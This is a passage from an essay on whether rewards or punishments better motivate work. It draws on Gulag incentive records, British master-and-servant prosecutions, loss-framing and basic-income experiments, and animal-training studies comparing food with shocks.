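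By the late 1940s, many officials thought these incentives were too weak. In January 1948 the head of one enterprise complained that productivity was falling because prisoners no longer got extra hot dishes for exceeding their norms. The minister, Sergei Kruglov, wrote to the government in early 1949 that there were too few prisoners for all the work. He wanted to pay them wages so that they would have a reason to produce more and could buy extra food, which would make more of them fit to work. He also pointed out that other ministries paid much more for borrowed prisoners than for civilian workers, because prisoners needed so many guards.

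The government introduced wages in most camps in April 1950. Two years later, working prisoners at Norilsk received an average of about 225 roubles a month in cash after deductions. This was roughly 15% of what civilians earned in comparable jobs, although prisoners also got food and housing. Nearly 5,000 prisoners received more than 500 roubles a month, while more than 8,000 received less than 75.

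In 1952 an inspector called wages a major incentive for most prisoners to raise productivity. The camp's deputy director wrote that skilled prisoners, in particular, were working much more efficiently. Both theories about the task would predict this. But in May 1950, a month after the change in pay, Norilsk also began to shorten sentences for good work, and the officials' remarks don't separate the effect of pay from that of earlier release.

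### Trading work for freedom

Ertz (2003), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, examined these shorter sentences across the whole camp system. A prisoner who met his norm earned "workday credits", each taking one day off his sentence. The table gives the general scale from 1948. The last column shows how long a man with a ten-year sentence would serve if he worked 309 days a year, the usual number under the rules of the late 1940s.

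| Share of the norm completed | Credits per working day | Years served out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100–110% | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| 111–120% | 0.75 | 6.1 |
| 121–135% | 1 | 5.4 |
| 136–150% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 151% or more | 2 | 3.7 |

Norilsk's director complained that these norms were too hard to exceed in the Arctic. Without waiting for final approval, he let prisoners earn the top rate for completing 121% or 136% of the norm, depending on their branch of work.

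Officials had introduced credits in almost all camps by the mid-1930s. In 1939 Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the NKVD, had the government abolish them and cancel the days prisoners had already earned. After the war, officials restored credits at a few important building sites. They suspended them in March 1948 and brought them back two months later in the gold-mining camps of the Far East. Officials slowly extended credits to other camps, but did not reach every camp until 1954, after Stalin's death.

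Beria said he abolished credits because the best prisoners were leaving after serving a half or a third of their sentences, and this turnover would make it hard to carry out the new five-year plan. The chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, replied that the camps' own figures didn't support this claim. But the Gulag's planners had warned in February 1939 that they would soon need almost 1.5 million prisoners and would be more than 130,000 short. Ertz thinks this shortage was the real motive. If so, Beria gave up credits because they reduced his workforce, not because they failed to motivate prisoners. He hoped that better food for good workers and harsher punishment for bad ones would keep productivity up. After the war, officials judged that the remaining incentives were "utterly insufficient".

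The best figure for the effect of credits comes from some of the first building sites to get them back. Officials reported that the share of prisoners who exceeded their norms by more than 25% had doubled, to over half of all workers. However, the officials chose these sites for their importance, and there was no comparison with similar sites without credits.

Credits also led prisoners to reveal skills they had been hiding. One Gulag manager remarked that men who had always looked for a comfortable job in a storeroom or an office were now asking to do the main work, and complaining that nobody was using their previously hidden qualifications. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that forced workers have an incentive to be less useful than they could be. Threats couldn't easily have revealed these skills, because officials didn't know which prisoners had them.

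The camps lost a considerable amount of labour by releasing prisoners early. A prisoner could earn one credit a day by completing 121% of his norm, which nearly halved the time he served. If the courts kept sending the same number of people, a camp would eventually have about half as many prisoners, each doing about 1.2 times as much work, so its total output would fall to around 60% of what it had been. Output would rise at first, since prisoners would work harder at once and leave only later. But Ertz calculates that officials would have had to be extraordinarily impatient for the early gain to justify the later loss.

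Ertz concludes that officials probably cared more about profit. Each prisoner cost about the same to feed and guard however hard he worked. For example, a camp with 1,000 prisoners who each produced 100 roubles' worth of goods and cost 95 roubles to keep would make a profit of 5,000 roubles. If credits left it with 500 prisoners who each produced 120 roubles' worth, its profit would rise to 12,500 roubles, even though it would produce much less. In practice, the Gulag as a whole never covered its full costs. Ertz accepts that his account of what officials wanted is partly speculative.

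An employer who rewards work with freedom also loses his best workers first. In 1953 officials at Norilsk complained that the most skilled prisoners had left during the previous two years, and that 80% of those arriving had no qualifications.

### Faked work

Most of these figures show how much work people reported, which is not always how much they did. Prisoners called faked work *tukhta* or *tufta*. *Tukhta* (Welsh, 2023) collects descriptions of it from survivors' memoirs. One survivor, Gustaw Herling, said that no brigade could exceed its norm without it.

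Victor Herman, an American whom Soviet authorities arrested in 1938, had to fill a railway wagon with timber in the Siberian forest, in the cold and without food. He noticed that he was sitting on a log under the snow. Earlier workers had laid a ramp of logs there to roll timber down the hill, so he cut those up instead of felling trees. He then stacked the pieces crosswise with gaps between them so the wagon would fill faster. The guard couldn't have seen the gaps without climbing in.

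Officials based rations on the whole brigade's output, which gave hungry prisoners a reason to push the weaker ones to work. It also gave all of them a reason to exaggerate how much they had done. Several survivors thought the larger ration rarely made up for the energy needed to earn it. If they were right, a prisoner who honestly exceeded his norm could end up hungrier than one who didn't try, so faking was often sensible.

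Welsh regards *tukhta*, the false reporting of work, as both a form of resistance and a way to survive. He relies on accounts by survivors, who may have been better at *tukhta* than most prisoners. But the camps' own records also contain signs of it. In the early 1930s, criminals who avoided work were receiving credits while some hard workers got none. In 1949 the head of the Gulag threatened to prosecute anyone who falsified credits.

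Rewards don't solve the problem of false reports. A man has as much reason to lie for extra bread or an earlier release as to avoid a beating. His managers also earned bonuses for exceeding their targets, so they had little reason to check closely. Some of the reported doubling in good workers may therefore have been a rise in false reports, and nobody knows how much.

### The camps as a threat to everyone else

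The labour camps may also have made people outside them work harder. "Stalin's no-shirking condition", a column on VoxEU, adapts a model by the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz. In the original model, employers can't watch everyone, but workers still make an effort because anyone caught idling will lose his job and his income. The Soviet Union had no unemployment, so the column replaces the threat of unemployment with the threat of the camps.

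Suppose a factory worker saves 2 units of effort by idling, but runs a one in ten risk of being caught and sent to a camp. Idling is worth the risk unless the camp is at least 20 units worse than his job. If life in the camp is worth −5 to him, the job must be worth at least 15 to keep him working. If the government makes camp life harsher, lowering its worth to −15, the job need only be worth 5. The government can then cut wages without making people work less, and spend the savings on factories and weapons.

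The column estimates that the Soviet authorities imprisoned about half of one percent of the civilian labour force each year under Stalin. At that rate, the camps would eventually hold about two million people, or nearly three percent of the working population. In this model, punishing a small group motivates everybody else, so a visitor to a Soviet factory could have seen people working for wages without seeing the threat that also motivated them.

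The model also implies that arresting people at random reduces production, because someone who may end up in a camp however hard he works has less to gain by working. The government could restore his motivation only by paying him more. Stalin told people to denounce faults at work even if they were right only 5% of the time, which would have weakened the threat of the camps for the same reason. According to the column, the worst years of terror had no economic justification.

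Rewards inside the camps would also have weakened the camps' threat to civilians. If wages and better food raised the value of camp life from −15 to −10, a factory job would have to be worth 10 instead of 5 to keep the same gap. So an official who wanted prisoners to work harder would have wanted to feed them better than one who wanted to frighten civilians.

This theory, which comes with some rough estimates, explains how camps could have held down wages. It doesn't show that Soviet workers were thinking about the camps when they decided how hard to work. Many may have worked for the pay, or because they believed in what they were building.

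### Rewards within captivity

The records from plantations and camps are strong evidence that rewards are still needed where force is available. Southern overseers could whip slow pickers, but they also rewarded fast ones. Soviet officials could starve or isolate prisoners, yet they repeatedly asked the government for permission to pay them.

But few of these rewards left the workers better off than if they had never been captured, and the rewards did not necessarily make life pleasant. A theatre seat might have been a pleasure, but extra bread mostly relieved hunger, which could be fatal. In 1942 and 1943, about a quarter of all prisoners in the camps died each year. At Norilsk, where officials selected healthier prisoners and food was somewhat better, the figure was 5.5%.

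Norilsk often kept prisoners on after their release as "free" workers who weren't allowed to leave the town. In 1950 its director counted 25,000 free workers, but about 20,000 of them were former convicts, exiles or people the state had forcibly settled there.

None of these owners or officials gave up force altogether, so their records can't show how much work rewards alone would have produced. The other 5,000 free workers at Norilsk are the closest thing to a test. In the late 1940s, people who signed up for three years got double pay with regular increases, and a six-month paid holiday after two and a half years. So rewards could persuade some people to work in the Arctic, although prisoners did most of the hardest jobs. The government never found out what it would have cost to hire everyone this way, because it could send prisoners instead.

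## What paid work shows

Much like the volunteers at Norilsk, most people who work for money today took the job for the pay, were not captured, and can leave. By that description, ordinary employment already runs on reward, but employers have also beaten legally free workers and sent them to prison, and many still rely on the threat of dismissal.

### Beatings in the mills

The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle writes that Britain's first rural textile mills, which date from 1769, hired child apprentices as their main workers. Critics attacked the factories for harsh punishment, low wages and unhealthy conditions. The punishment of one ten-year-old girl led to an official examination. *Through Eyes in the Storm* (Galbi, 1996) uses that examination as a source on the lives of women who had worked in factories as children.

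In 1982 the economist Clark Nardinelli reasoned that if families could choose between mills, a mill known for beating children would have to pay them more than a gentler one. He compared children's wages and argued that they did earn more where employers beat them.

The extra pay could have compensated families for the beatings, or the beatings may have got more work out of the children and the mills passed on some of the proceeds. Both explanations fit Chwe's view that employers beat children because children had poor alternatives. But neither shows that the children agreed to be beaten, since parents usually chose the mill and collected the wage, including any compensation.

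Nardinelli's wider claim, that child labour was a sensible response to the Industrial Revolution, shocked many historians. Critics doubted that a model of individual choice could explain why families sent young children into the mills. But if the mills did pay a premium for being able to beat children, they could have spent that money on rewards for good work instead. Robert Owen's profits suggest that a mill could make money without beating children.

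### Prison for leaving a job

Under the Master and Servant Acts, an adult manual worker in British industry who broke his contract committed a crime, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. An act of 1823 allowed up to three months of hard labour, which could mean walking a treadmill. A reform in 1867 made a fine the first penalty, but a worker who couldn't pay or refused to go back to work could still be jailed. Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875.

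Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, report that employers brought more than 10,000 of these prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875, more than the number for petty theft. Most of the prosecuted workers had left before their contracts ended. In the median district in an 1874 parliamentary report, over two-thirds of cases were against workers who had left early.

Idleness was a smaller concern, partly because many workers in textiles, iron and coal already earned piece rates, a fixed sum for each unit they produced. A weaver could therefore work fast for the money and stay at the mill for fear of prison. Anyone who looked only at her pay would have missed the threat of punishment and concluded that the mill ran on reward.

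The threat of jail was often enough to get a worker back to his job without a sentence. In a typical case, the employer complained, officers arrested the worker, and a magistrate threatened to jail him unless he went back, which he usually did. Employers won at least 70% of their cases in every set of records that Naidu and Yuchtman cite, and a case cost them at most 40 shillings in fees.

Employers used the law most when workers had most to gain by leaving. The two economists compared districts with and without a given industry as the price of its product rose and fell. When iron prices rose by 25%, a district in an iron-producing county had about 16 more prosecutions a year. The increase was almost 7 for coal, and about 10 for textiles in the county with the most textile workers. The average district had 48 prosecutions a year. Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which local officials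 brought, did not rise and fall with these prices, so the increases were probably not just the result of magistrates becoming stricter in good times.

#### A punishment that workers might want

Naidu and Yuchtman offer a surprisingly favourable interpretation of this law. Suppose a miner's work is worth 12 shillings a week in a slump and 20 in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally common. The average is 16, but he would accept 15 if he could have it every week. A mine owner would agree, because he loses 3 shillings a week in slumps and makes 5 in booms.

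When the boom arrives, another mine offers the man 20. If the miner can leave, the first owner bears the losses but misses the profits, so the owner won't offer a steady 15 to begin with. The threat of prison lets the owner believe the miner's promise to stay.

Some workers did want long contracts. When coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one in 1844, the miners asked for six months. A witness told Parliament that men at an ironworks disliked that their employer could dismiss them at any time.

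If this interpretation is right, wages should have risen after 1875 and followed the market more closely, and both happened. Because wages were rising everywhere in this period, Naidu and Yuchtman compared counties. Where prosecutions per head had been 70% higher, wages rose by about 1% to 1.5% more after repeal. Some versions of the estimate are much smaller, and Naidu and Yuchtman can't rule out that something else changed in the high-prosecution counties at about the same time.

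Trade unions campaigned to repeal the law, which is evidence against the view that it served workers. Naidu and Yuchtman answer that employers also used the law against unions. A worker who disliked the penalties could have insisted on a short contract, but he couldn't stop his employer from prosecuting others who organised. Unions and friendly societies (clubs that paid members who fell ill) had also begun to provide some of the security that long contracts once gave.

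Even a miner who gained from the arrangement stayed partly because he could be punished by law for leaving when a better job was open to him. Repeal removed this threat, and British mills and mines kept operating. Judging by the wage figures, employers seem to have replaced some of its effect with money, though a comparison between counties can't show what this cost the whole country.

### The threat of dismissal

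An employer who can't beat or jail workers can still stop paying them. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), a chapter on getting effort from people whose effort is hard to see, begins with an employer who has no punishment harsher than withholding pay.

In his example, a company hires an executive who can make an effort that costs him 10. The company's profit will be either 400 or zero, and his effort raises the chance of the 400 from 0.5 to 0.9. Like the picker in Chwe's model, he has no money to lose to a fine. So the company pays him nothing for failure and 10 / 0.4 = 25 for success, calculated the same way as the picker's bonus.

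He expects to net 0.9 × 25 − 10 = 12.5, although he would have taken the job for 5. The company expects 337.5, compared with 195 if it had hired him cheaply and let him idle. The reward gets all the effort the company wants, and the company can easily afford it because the effort is worth so much.

But a job that pays more than it has to is also a job that people are afraid to lose. This is the idea behind the 1984 model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, which the VoxEU column adapted to the Soviet camps. In its simplest form, the condition for working is

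q × (J − U) ≥ e

where q is the chance that the employer catches and sacks an idler, J is what the job is worth to the worker, U is what being out of work is worth to him, and e is the effort he would save by idling.

Suppose an apple picker who idles for a week saves effort worth $20 but has a one in ten chance of being caught and fired. He will work only if losing the job would cost him at least $200. If every orchard pays the same and he can start at another the next morning, losing the job costs him nothing, so he idles.

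One orchard can keep its pickers working by paying more than the others. When the others raise their wages to match, the difference disappears, but labour now costs more everywhere, so the orchards hire fewer people. A picker who loses his job then has to wait for another. If work leaves him $50 a week better off than unemployment does, the prospect of waiting four weeks on average is enough to keep him working. Rasmusen jokes that the hungry people at the factory gates are socially valuable, because the fear of joining them keeps others working, provided they aren't paid for being there.

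As with the hungry man's wage, whether this picker works for a reward depends on the baseline. In the model, he faces unemployment only because employers all pay wages high enough to make losing the job hurt. The orchard owners have together made his alternatives worse, though no single owner has. If the baseline is his situation before anyone interfered, their joint effect on his alternatives looks partly like a punishment, although none of them intended it as one.

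The model also implies that anything that makes unemployment easier to bear weakens the threat. If benefits halve the weekly loss to $25, the picker must expect eight weeks without work instead of four for the threat to still work, or the orchard has to pay more or check more often. An employer who wanted to use the threat less could pay people for good results, as the company did with its executive, though that works less well where results depend mostly on luck.

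None of this shows how many people work because they fear being sacked. The model was meant to explain why unemployment exists, and Rasmusen says it doesn't explain why unemployment rises and falls so much. Counting dismissals wouldn't show this either, for the same reason that counting whippings didn't.

### Bonuses that the employer can take back

Economists can't easily vary how much people fear losing their jobs, but they can present the same bonus as either something to win or something to lose. Many people are loss averse, meaning they mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. A loss-averse worker who gets $100 in advance and has to return it after a bad month should therefore try harder than one who gets $100 after a good month.

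IZA World of Labor, which summarises research in labour economics, describes an experiment in which students worked at 57% of the maximum possible productivity when they could earn a bonus and at 74% when they faced an equivalent penalty. The stakes were low, however, and the article questions whether the result would carry over to people in real jobs.

In the best-known workplace test, published in 2012, Tanjim Hossain and John List described bonuses as gains to some workers in a Chinese electronics factory and as losses to others. Teams produced about 1% more when the bonus was described as a loss, while individuals' output differed little. An employer can get this increase by rewording a letter, but it is much smaller than the 17 percentage points in the student experiment.

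#### Teachers and car dealers

Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, ran a larger version in nine schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois. Some teachers could earn a year-end bonus if their pupils improved in mathematics. Others received a lump sum around September and had to repay some or all of it if their pupils fell short. Teachers with the same results ended up with the same amount of money under either scheme.

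In the first year, the prepaid bonus raised mathematics scores by 0.234 standard deviations, and the ordinary bonus raised them by 0.1, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The first effect is large, since by their account replacing a teacher with one who is one standard deviation better raises scores by roughly 0.15 to 0.24. In the second year, neither bonus had any effect. With both years pooled, the estimates are 0.124 for the prepaid bonus and 0.051 for the ordinary one.

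Fryer and colleagues say that teachers and pupils moved between groups between years, which may have made the second result less clear. They also accept that the first result may not replicate. About 90% of teachers chose to take part, and more joined in the second year, so the prospect of repaying money deterred few people.

A car manufacturer hoped to raise sales with the same idea. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 American car dealerships to receive their sales bonuses, worth $66 million in total, before or after each month's sales. Over four months, dealers paid in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month than they otherwise would have. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time, so the loss is uncertain, but the experiment showed no sign of a gain.

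Pierce and colleagues think that the threat of losing money makes people avoid losses, which does not always mean working harder. Suppose a picker must fill 40 crates to keep a prepaid bonus. He can pick the low branches and be sure of 40, or use a ladder and get 60 on a good day and 35 on a bad one. The ladder averages 47.5 crates if good and bad days are equally common. The more he hates giving money back, the more likely he is to pick the low branches.

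The dealers had a similar choice because they had separate targets for two groups of cars. With prepayment, fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target that carried the larger bonus. Some sold enough to reach it. Others sold fewer of those cars, and there is some evidence that they shifted their effort to the group with the smaller bonus. Overall, though, sales of that second group fell.

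#### What the experiments add up to

The contrast between students and car dealers is typical. Pierce and colleagues discuss a 2022 meta-analysis by Ferraro and Tracy, which combined the results of earlier experiments and found that loss framing raised output by about a third of a standard deviation in laboratories and by almost nothing in the field. Part of the laboratory effect may come from researchers publishing small experiments only when they worked. Pierce and colleagues add that people in laboratory tasks can usually avoid a loss only by trying harder, while people in real jobs have several ways to avoid one.

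Later results are still mixed. Buckley, Roussillon and Teyssier (2025), in *Loss and gain framing to encourage repeated real-effort provision*, paid people in a laboratory for small, repetitive tasks. Loss framing did not make them work more, and some worked less. It also tended to make them more stressed. But *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026) reports that university students did better when their course scores were presented as losses, and that the effect did not fade over the semester. Marks are not wages, though, and students can't leave a harsh marking scheme for better pay elsewhere, as some workers can.

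These experiments test one mild kind of punishment. No participant risked going hungry, and most were better off with the bonus scheme than without it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people would keep working if they no longer feared being fired. They suggest that an employer who has decided to pay a bonus loses little by paying it after the work is done, as a plain reward.

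### Mood and output

Bostrom's hopeful case also needs pleasant feelings to make people more productive, and a few studies have tested that on human workers.

In 2015, Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi published experiments with more than 700 participants, mostly students at a British university. Participants added rows of two-digit numbers for ten minutes, and their pay rose with each correct answer. Those who had first watched a comedy clip or received free chocolate, fruit and drinks got through about 12% more work than the others. They attempted more sums with about the same accuracy, which is weak evidence against the idea that cheerful workers are careless.

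Like the emulation's remembered holiday, the clip and the chocolate came before the work, so they weren't rewards for adding numbers. The chocolate may also have worked through gratitude. Someone who has accepted a gift may feel she owes the giver some effort, whether or not the gift has cheered her up.

The researchers also asked participants about recent deaths and serious illnesses in their families. Those who reported one were less happy and solved fewer sums. But the researchers could not assign this unhappiness at random, and it may not fully explain the lower scores, because grieving people may also be sleeping badly or distracted by thoughts of their relative.

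The addition task also lasted only ten minutes. Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward studied about 1,800 people who sold telephone and broadband contracts from British call centres. Each week for six months, the workers reported how happy they had been, and the researchers matched the answers to their sales.

Good sales might make workers happy, so the researchers used the weather to test whether happiness also raises sales. Gloomy weather lowered workers' mood more in call centres with large windows, and since the customers were spread across the country, local rain shouldn't have changed what they wanted to buy. The researchers found that better moods raised sales, and an early account of the work put happy workers' advantage at about 13%. Most of that advantage came from turning more calls into sales rather than making more calls.

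This evidence is stronger than the laboratory evidence, but it comes from telephone sales, one of the jobs where a cheerful voice is most useful. Bostrom suggested that cheer might help a receptionist but be wasted on other workers. The method is valid only if grey skies affect sales through mood alone, and they could also make people sleepy.

Both studies compared happier people with people in an ordinary mood, who were students given no chocolate in one study and salespeople on rainy days in the other. The results make it plausible that a slightly happier workforce would produce slightly more. Neither study tested fear, so we can't tell from them whether workers who dread making mistakes would produce more than either group.

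### How people feel while they work

Even if good moods help, employers don't seem to produce many of them. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) used a phone app that asked people in Britain at random moments how happy they felt, what they were doing and who was with them. Tens of thousands of people sent more than a million answers. They compared each person's answers at different times, so the results don't simply reflect unhappy people being more likely to work.

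Paid work ranked second to last for happiness among 40 activities, above only being ill in bed. People were several points less happy on a 100-point scale while working than when they weren't. The drop was smaller when they could combine work with another activity, and it also varied with the time of day and who they were with.

People who were willing to answer an app all day did not perfectly represent British workers. But the main difficulty is that their answers show only that work feels worse than the alternatives at that moment, such as lunch with friends, and not that it feels bad. A man who rates his happiness at 70 on Saturday and 62 at his desk on Monday is less happy at work, but he may still be well above the hedonic zero, wherever that is on the scale.

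The app also doesn't measure any benefit a job brings people when they aren't working. Unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, even though they spend less time on paid work, which ranks just above illness. Some of the difference is due to money, and some may be due to company, status or having a reason to get up in the morning.

So most of these people probably don't find the work itself rewarding from moment to moment. Whether rewards drive their work then depends on whether they see their pay as a gain or as protection from something worse.

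### When people need the money less

One way to test whether people work out of fear is to give them money that doesn't depend on working. If someone works mainly because she is afraid she couldn't otherwise pay the rent, an income that covers the rent should remove much of her reason to work.

| | Who received the money | How much | What happened to their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | Lottery winners, whom researchers compared with similar players | Prizes of many sizes | Yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize |
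| OpenResearch trial, United States | 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | They worked a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group |
| German basic-income trial | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | They kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group |

David Cesarini and his colleagues published the Swedish study in 2017. A lottery is useful because luck decides who wins, and researchers can use tax records to follow winners' earnings for years. A winner of $100,000 would earn about $1,100 less a year. The drop came quickly and lasted, and was similar for men and women and across ages. Most winners kept working, although most prizes were too small to retire on.

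In the American trial, which reported in 2024, a second group of 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment averaged around 40% of recipients' household income. The people who received it worked fewer hours and were about two percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no clear sign that they had used the money to find better jobs.

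The German trial's result, reported in 2025, is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will work without being pushed, but 122 people are too few to detect a small change in hours. The participants were also young and had no partner or children at home, so they had fewer reasons than most people to want a shorter week.

If people work fewer hours after being given money, that does not prove that fear had been forcing them to work. A waitress who likes her job well enough might work five evenings a week, then give up Fridays to see her children when she is given extra money. She has in effect spent some of the money on free time. The wage had made her Friday shifts worth doing, but it matters less to her now that she has more money. Similarly, ordinary rewards motivate people less once they have had enough of them.

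Steady hours also don't prove that people enjoy their work. A German clerk who dislikes his job may keep his hours because he knows that the payments will stop in three years and that he will need a job then. His contract may not allow a shorter week. He may also be saving for a flat, in which case he is working for a reward he wants very much, even though he can't stand the job.

The trials also measure whether people turn up for work, but provide much less evidence of how hard they work. In the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, a monthly cheque makes dismissal less frightening, so a recipient could work the same hours but get less done. Nobody has good figures for that. And a trial gives the cheque to a few people in a labour market that stays the same. If everyone received it, abattoirs and night-cleaning firms might have to pay much more to keep their staff, and some might close.

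Even so, people in Texas who received $1,000 a month worked only about an hour less a week. If immediate need were all that kept them at work, many should have quit. A good part of the remaining work must rest on something else, though the need for money after the third year may be a large part of that.

### When pay weakens interest

Some people would do parts of their work for nothing, and psychologists have worried that paying them might make them less willing to do so. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the idea on nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. One or two weeks later, when the pens were out again but no reward was offered, those children spent about half as much time drawing as the others did. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise hadn't lost interest.

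One explanation is that the children came to see drawing as something they did for certificates. Another is that a promised reward feels like an attempt to control them. On either explanation, a reward can damage intrinsic motivation, which is interest in a task for its own sake.

Researchers argued for years about how much rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the experiments in 1994 and found no general loss of interest. The harm appeared mainly when people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, however well they did it. Praise increased interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They thought Cameron and Pierce had hidden the effect by including dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose. In their analysis, expected tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks,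 and praise again increased it.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their papers suggests. A bonus is unlikely to reduce people's interest in work they don't enjoy anyway, such as scraping barnacles. It is more of a risk for teachers or researchers, who may enjoy their work, and a reward for doing something well seems safer than one for simply doing it. Most of the experiments also end after a single reward and a few minutes of free time. That is very different from the experience of a pianist who has played for money for thirty years, and many professional musicians still play at home.

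*Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, collects 1,568 estimates of how financial incentives affect performance. After correction for the tendency to publish striking results, the effects in field experiments were zero or tiny, whether rewards were large or small, whether they were framed as gains or losses, and whether or not people had reasons other than money to do the task. If pay badly damaged interest, bonuses should often make people's work worse. These results offer little evidence that they do, or that they make it better.

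Cala and colleagues measured the effect of adding an incentive, usually for people who already had reasons to do the task. A salaried clerk may ignore a $50 bonus and still resign the week her salary stops. An average effect near zero could also combine a gain on dull tasks with a loss on interesting ones, although the researchers looked for such differences and found little. The wage is a much larger reward than any of these bonuses, and hardly any employers have been willing to test what happens without it.

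## What animal training shows

For more than a century, psychologists have trained some animals with rewards and others with punishments such as electric shocks. Hardly any employer would permit such an experiment on staff, so animal training allows cleaner comparisons than a factory or a plantation. Researchers need to assess separately how fast an animal learns, how reliably it then performs, and how it fares. For example, a dog might learn from one shock to stay off the sofa and obey for years, but still dread the living room.

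### Learning from mistakes

In 1912 the psychologists Hoge and Stocking trained rats to tell a right choice from a wrong one. Rats that got a shock for the wrong choice learned faster than rats that got food for the right one. Warden and Aylesworth found the same in the 1920s. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, collects such results in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He quotes a review reporting that people also learn to sort things into two categories faster from negative feedback.

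Several researchers thought this was because a learner gets more information from being told he is wrong than from being told he is right. Suppose a picker has to sort apples into crates A and B by a rule nobody has told him. If he puts an apple in A and the foreman says "wrong", he knows it belonged in B and that his rule needs changing. If the foreman says "right", his rule may still be bad, because he could have chosen the correct crate by luck. With four crates, "wrong" still leaves three possibilities, so its advantage should be smaller. A 1956 experiment with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

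This explanation is incomplete, because a picker who hears only "right" could treat silence as "wrong" and know just as much. The advantage seems to depend on learners noticing a shout more than silence. It doesn't depend on pain, since the people in the early experiments learned from a spoken "wrong". A trainer may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of punishment from a signal that doesn't hurt.

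The rat experiments also compared one strength of shock with one particular meal, and a weaker shock or a better meal might have changed the result. Solomon (1964) reviewed research on punishment and reported that changing only the punishment's intensity could make a behaviour disappear completely rather than decline temporarily. Food and shocks have no common unit, and neither do the pleasure and pain machines whose efficiency Knutsson thought nobody could compare.

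Stronger punishment doesn't always speed up learning. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice a shock whenever they entered the wrong one of two boxes. Stronger shocks produced faster learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but a medium shock worked best when they were hard to tell apart. *The effects of punishment intensity and stimulus characteristics on discriminative escape conditioning* (Clark, 1971) reports a similar pattern under some conditions but not others. These results give some support to Fenoaltea's view that fear spoils difficult work sooner than easy work.

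*Aversive Reinforcement Improves Visual Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees* (Avarguès-Weber, de Brito Sanchez and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments on bees that could fly off at any time. Bees learned to tell similar colours apart better when the wrong colour carried a bitter quinine solution, though quinine made no difference when the colours were easy to distinguish. The reward, sugar on the other colour, presumably kept the bees coming back, and the mild punishment improved their accuracy on the harder task.

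Quinine may help bees choose more accurately by slowing them down. *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning*, a study of bumblebees, cites growing evidence that bees choose more accurately when they take longer, and that what they find on the flowers affects how long they take. If so, a mild punishment can make a worker more careful, like the anxious bookkeeper in Bostrom's dark case, although a bitter taste is much milder than a life of dread.

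### Teaching dogs to come when called

Most of the recent research on training methods concerns dogs, and much of it is about electronic collars, which let a trainer shock a dog by remote control. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) compared three groups of 21 pet dogs whose owners had complained of problems off the lead, usually chasing. Each dog got up to 150 minutes of training over five days.

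Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers taught two of the groups, one with working collars and one without. They used some food and pressure from the lead with both groups. Members of an association that opposes the collars taught the last group and gave food about five times as often.

| | Collar trainers, with shocks | Collar trainers, without shocks | Reward-based trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
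| Obeyed the first "come" | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Never obeyed "come" | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Seconds before starting to come | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Obeyed the first "sit" | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Seconds before sitting | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.36 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, because the same people trained both groups and the dogs were randomly assigned. The shocks made no clear difference to obedience. But the trainers sometimes gave what looked like sharp pulls on the lead in both groups, so this compares more punishment with less, rather than with none.

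The reward-based trainers got better results, but they may simply have been more skilled. They also worked in spring, while the others worked through a snowy winter. China and colleagues looked for week-to-week variation in results within each group and found no sign of it.

In a commentary on the trial, Sargisson and McLean (2021) objected that most dogs already obeyed in the first session. This is a serious problem if the aim is to measure learning. The share of commands that dogs obeyed did not change reliably over the five days, so the trial mainly shows how well they performed, not how fast they improved. Dogs in the two groups with collar trainers even became slower to sit over the week. In *Response*, Cooper, Mills and China (2021) replied that the critics had misunderstood some of the statistics and referred them to other work from the same project.

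The trial is also limited because it measured whether the dogs came and sat, although 51 of the 63 were there because they chased things. The sheep were in pens, and the dogs spent about 70% of the time within a metre of the trainer. A dog that comes promptly in these conditions may still ignore its owner when a sheep runs.

### Stopping a chase

Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tested the harder task. They invited 30 dogs to a field in Florida where a motor pulled a strip of plastic along the ground at high speed. The 19 dogs that chased this lure consistently went on to the training. Two trainers, both experienced with shock collars, worked with all of them.

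Eight dogs heard the trainer say "banana" and got a shock just afterwards, when they reached the lure. Eleven others first learned that "banana" meant food, then heard the word as they ran towards the lure. For five of these, the lure moved at full speed from the start. For the other six, it began stationary, and the trainers planned to speed it up as the dogs improved.

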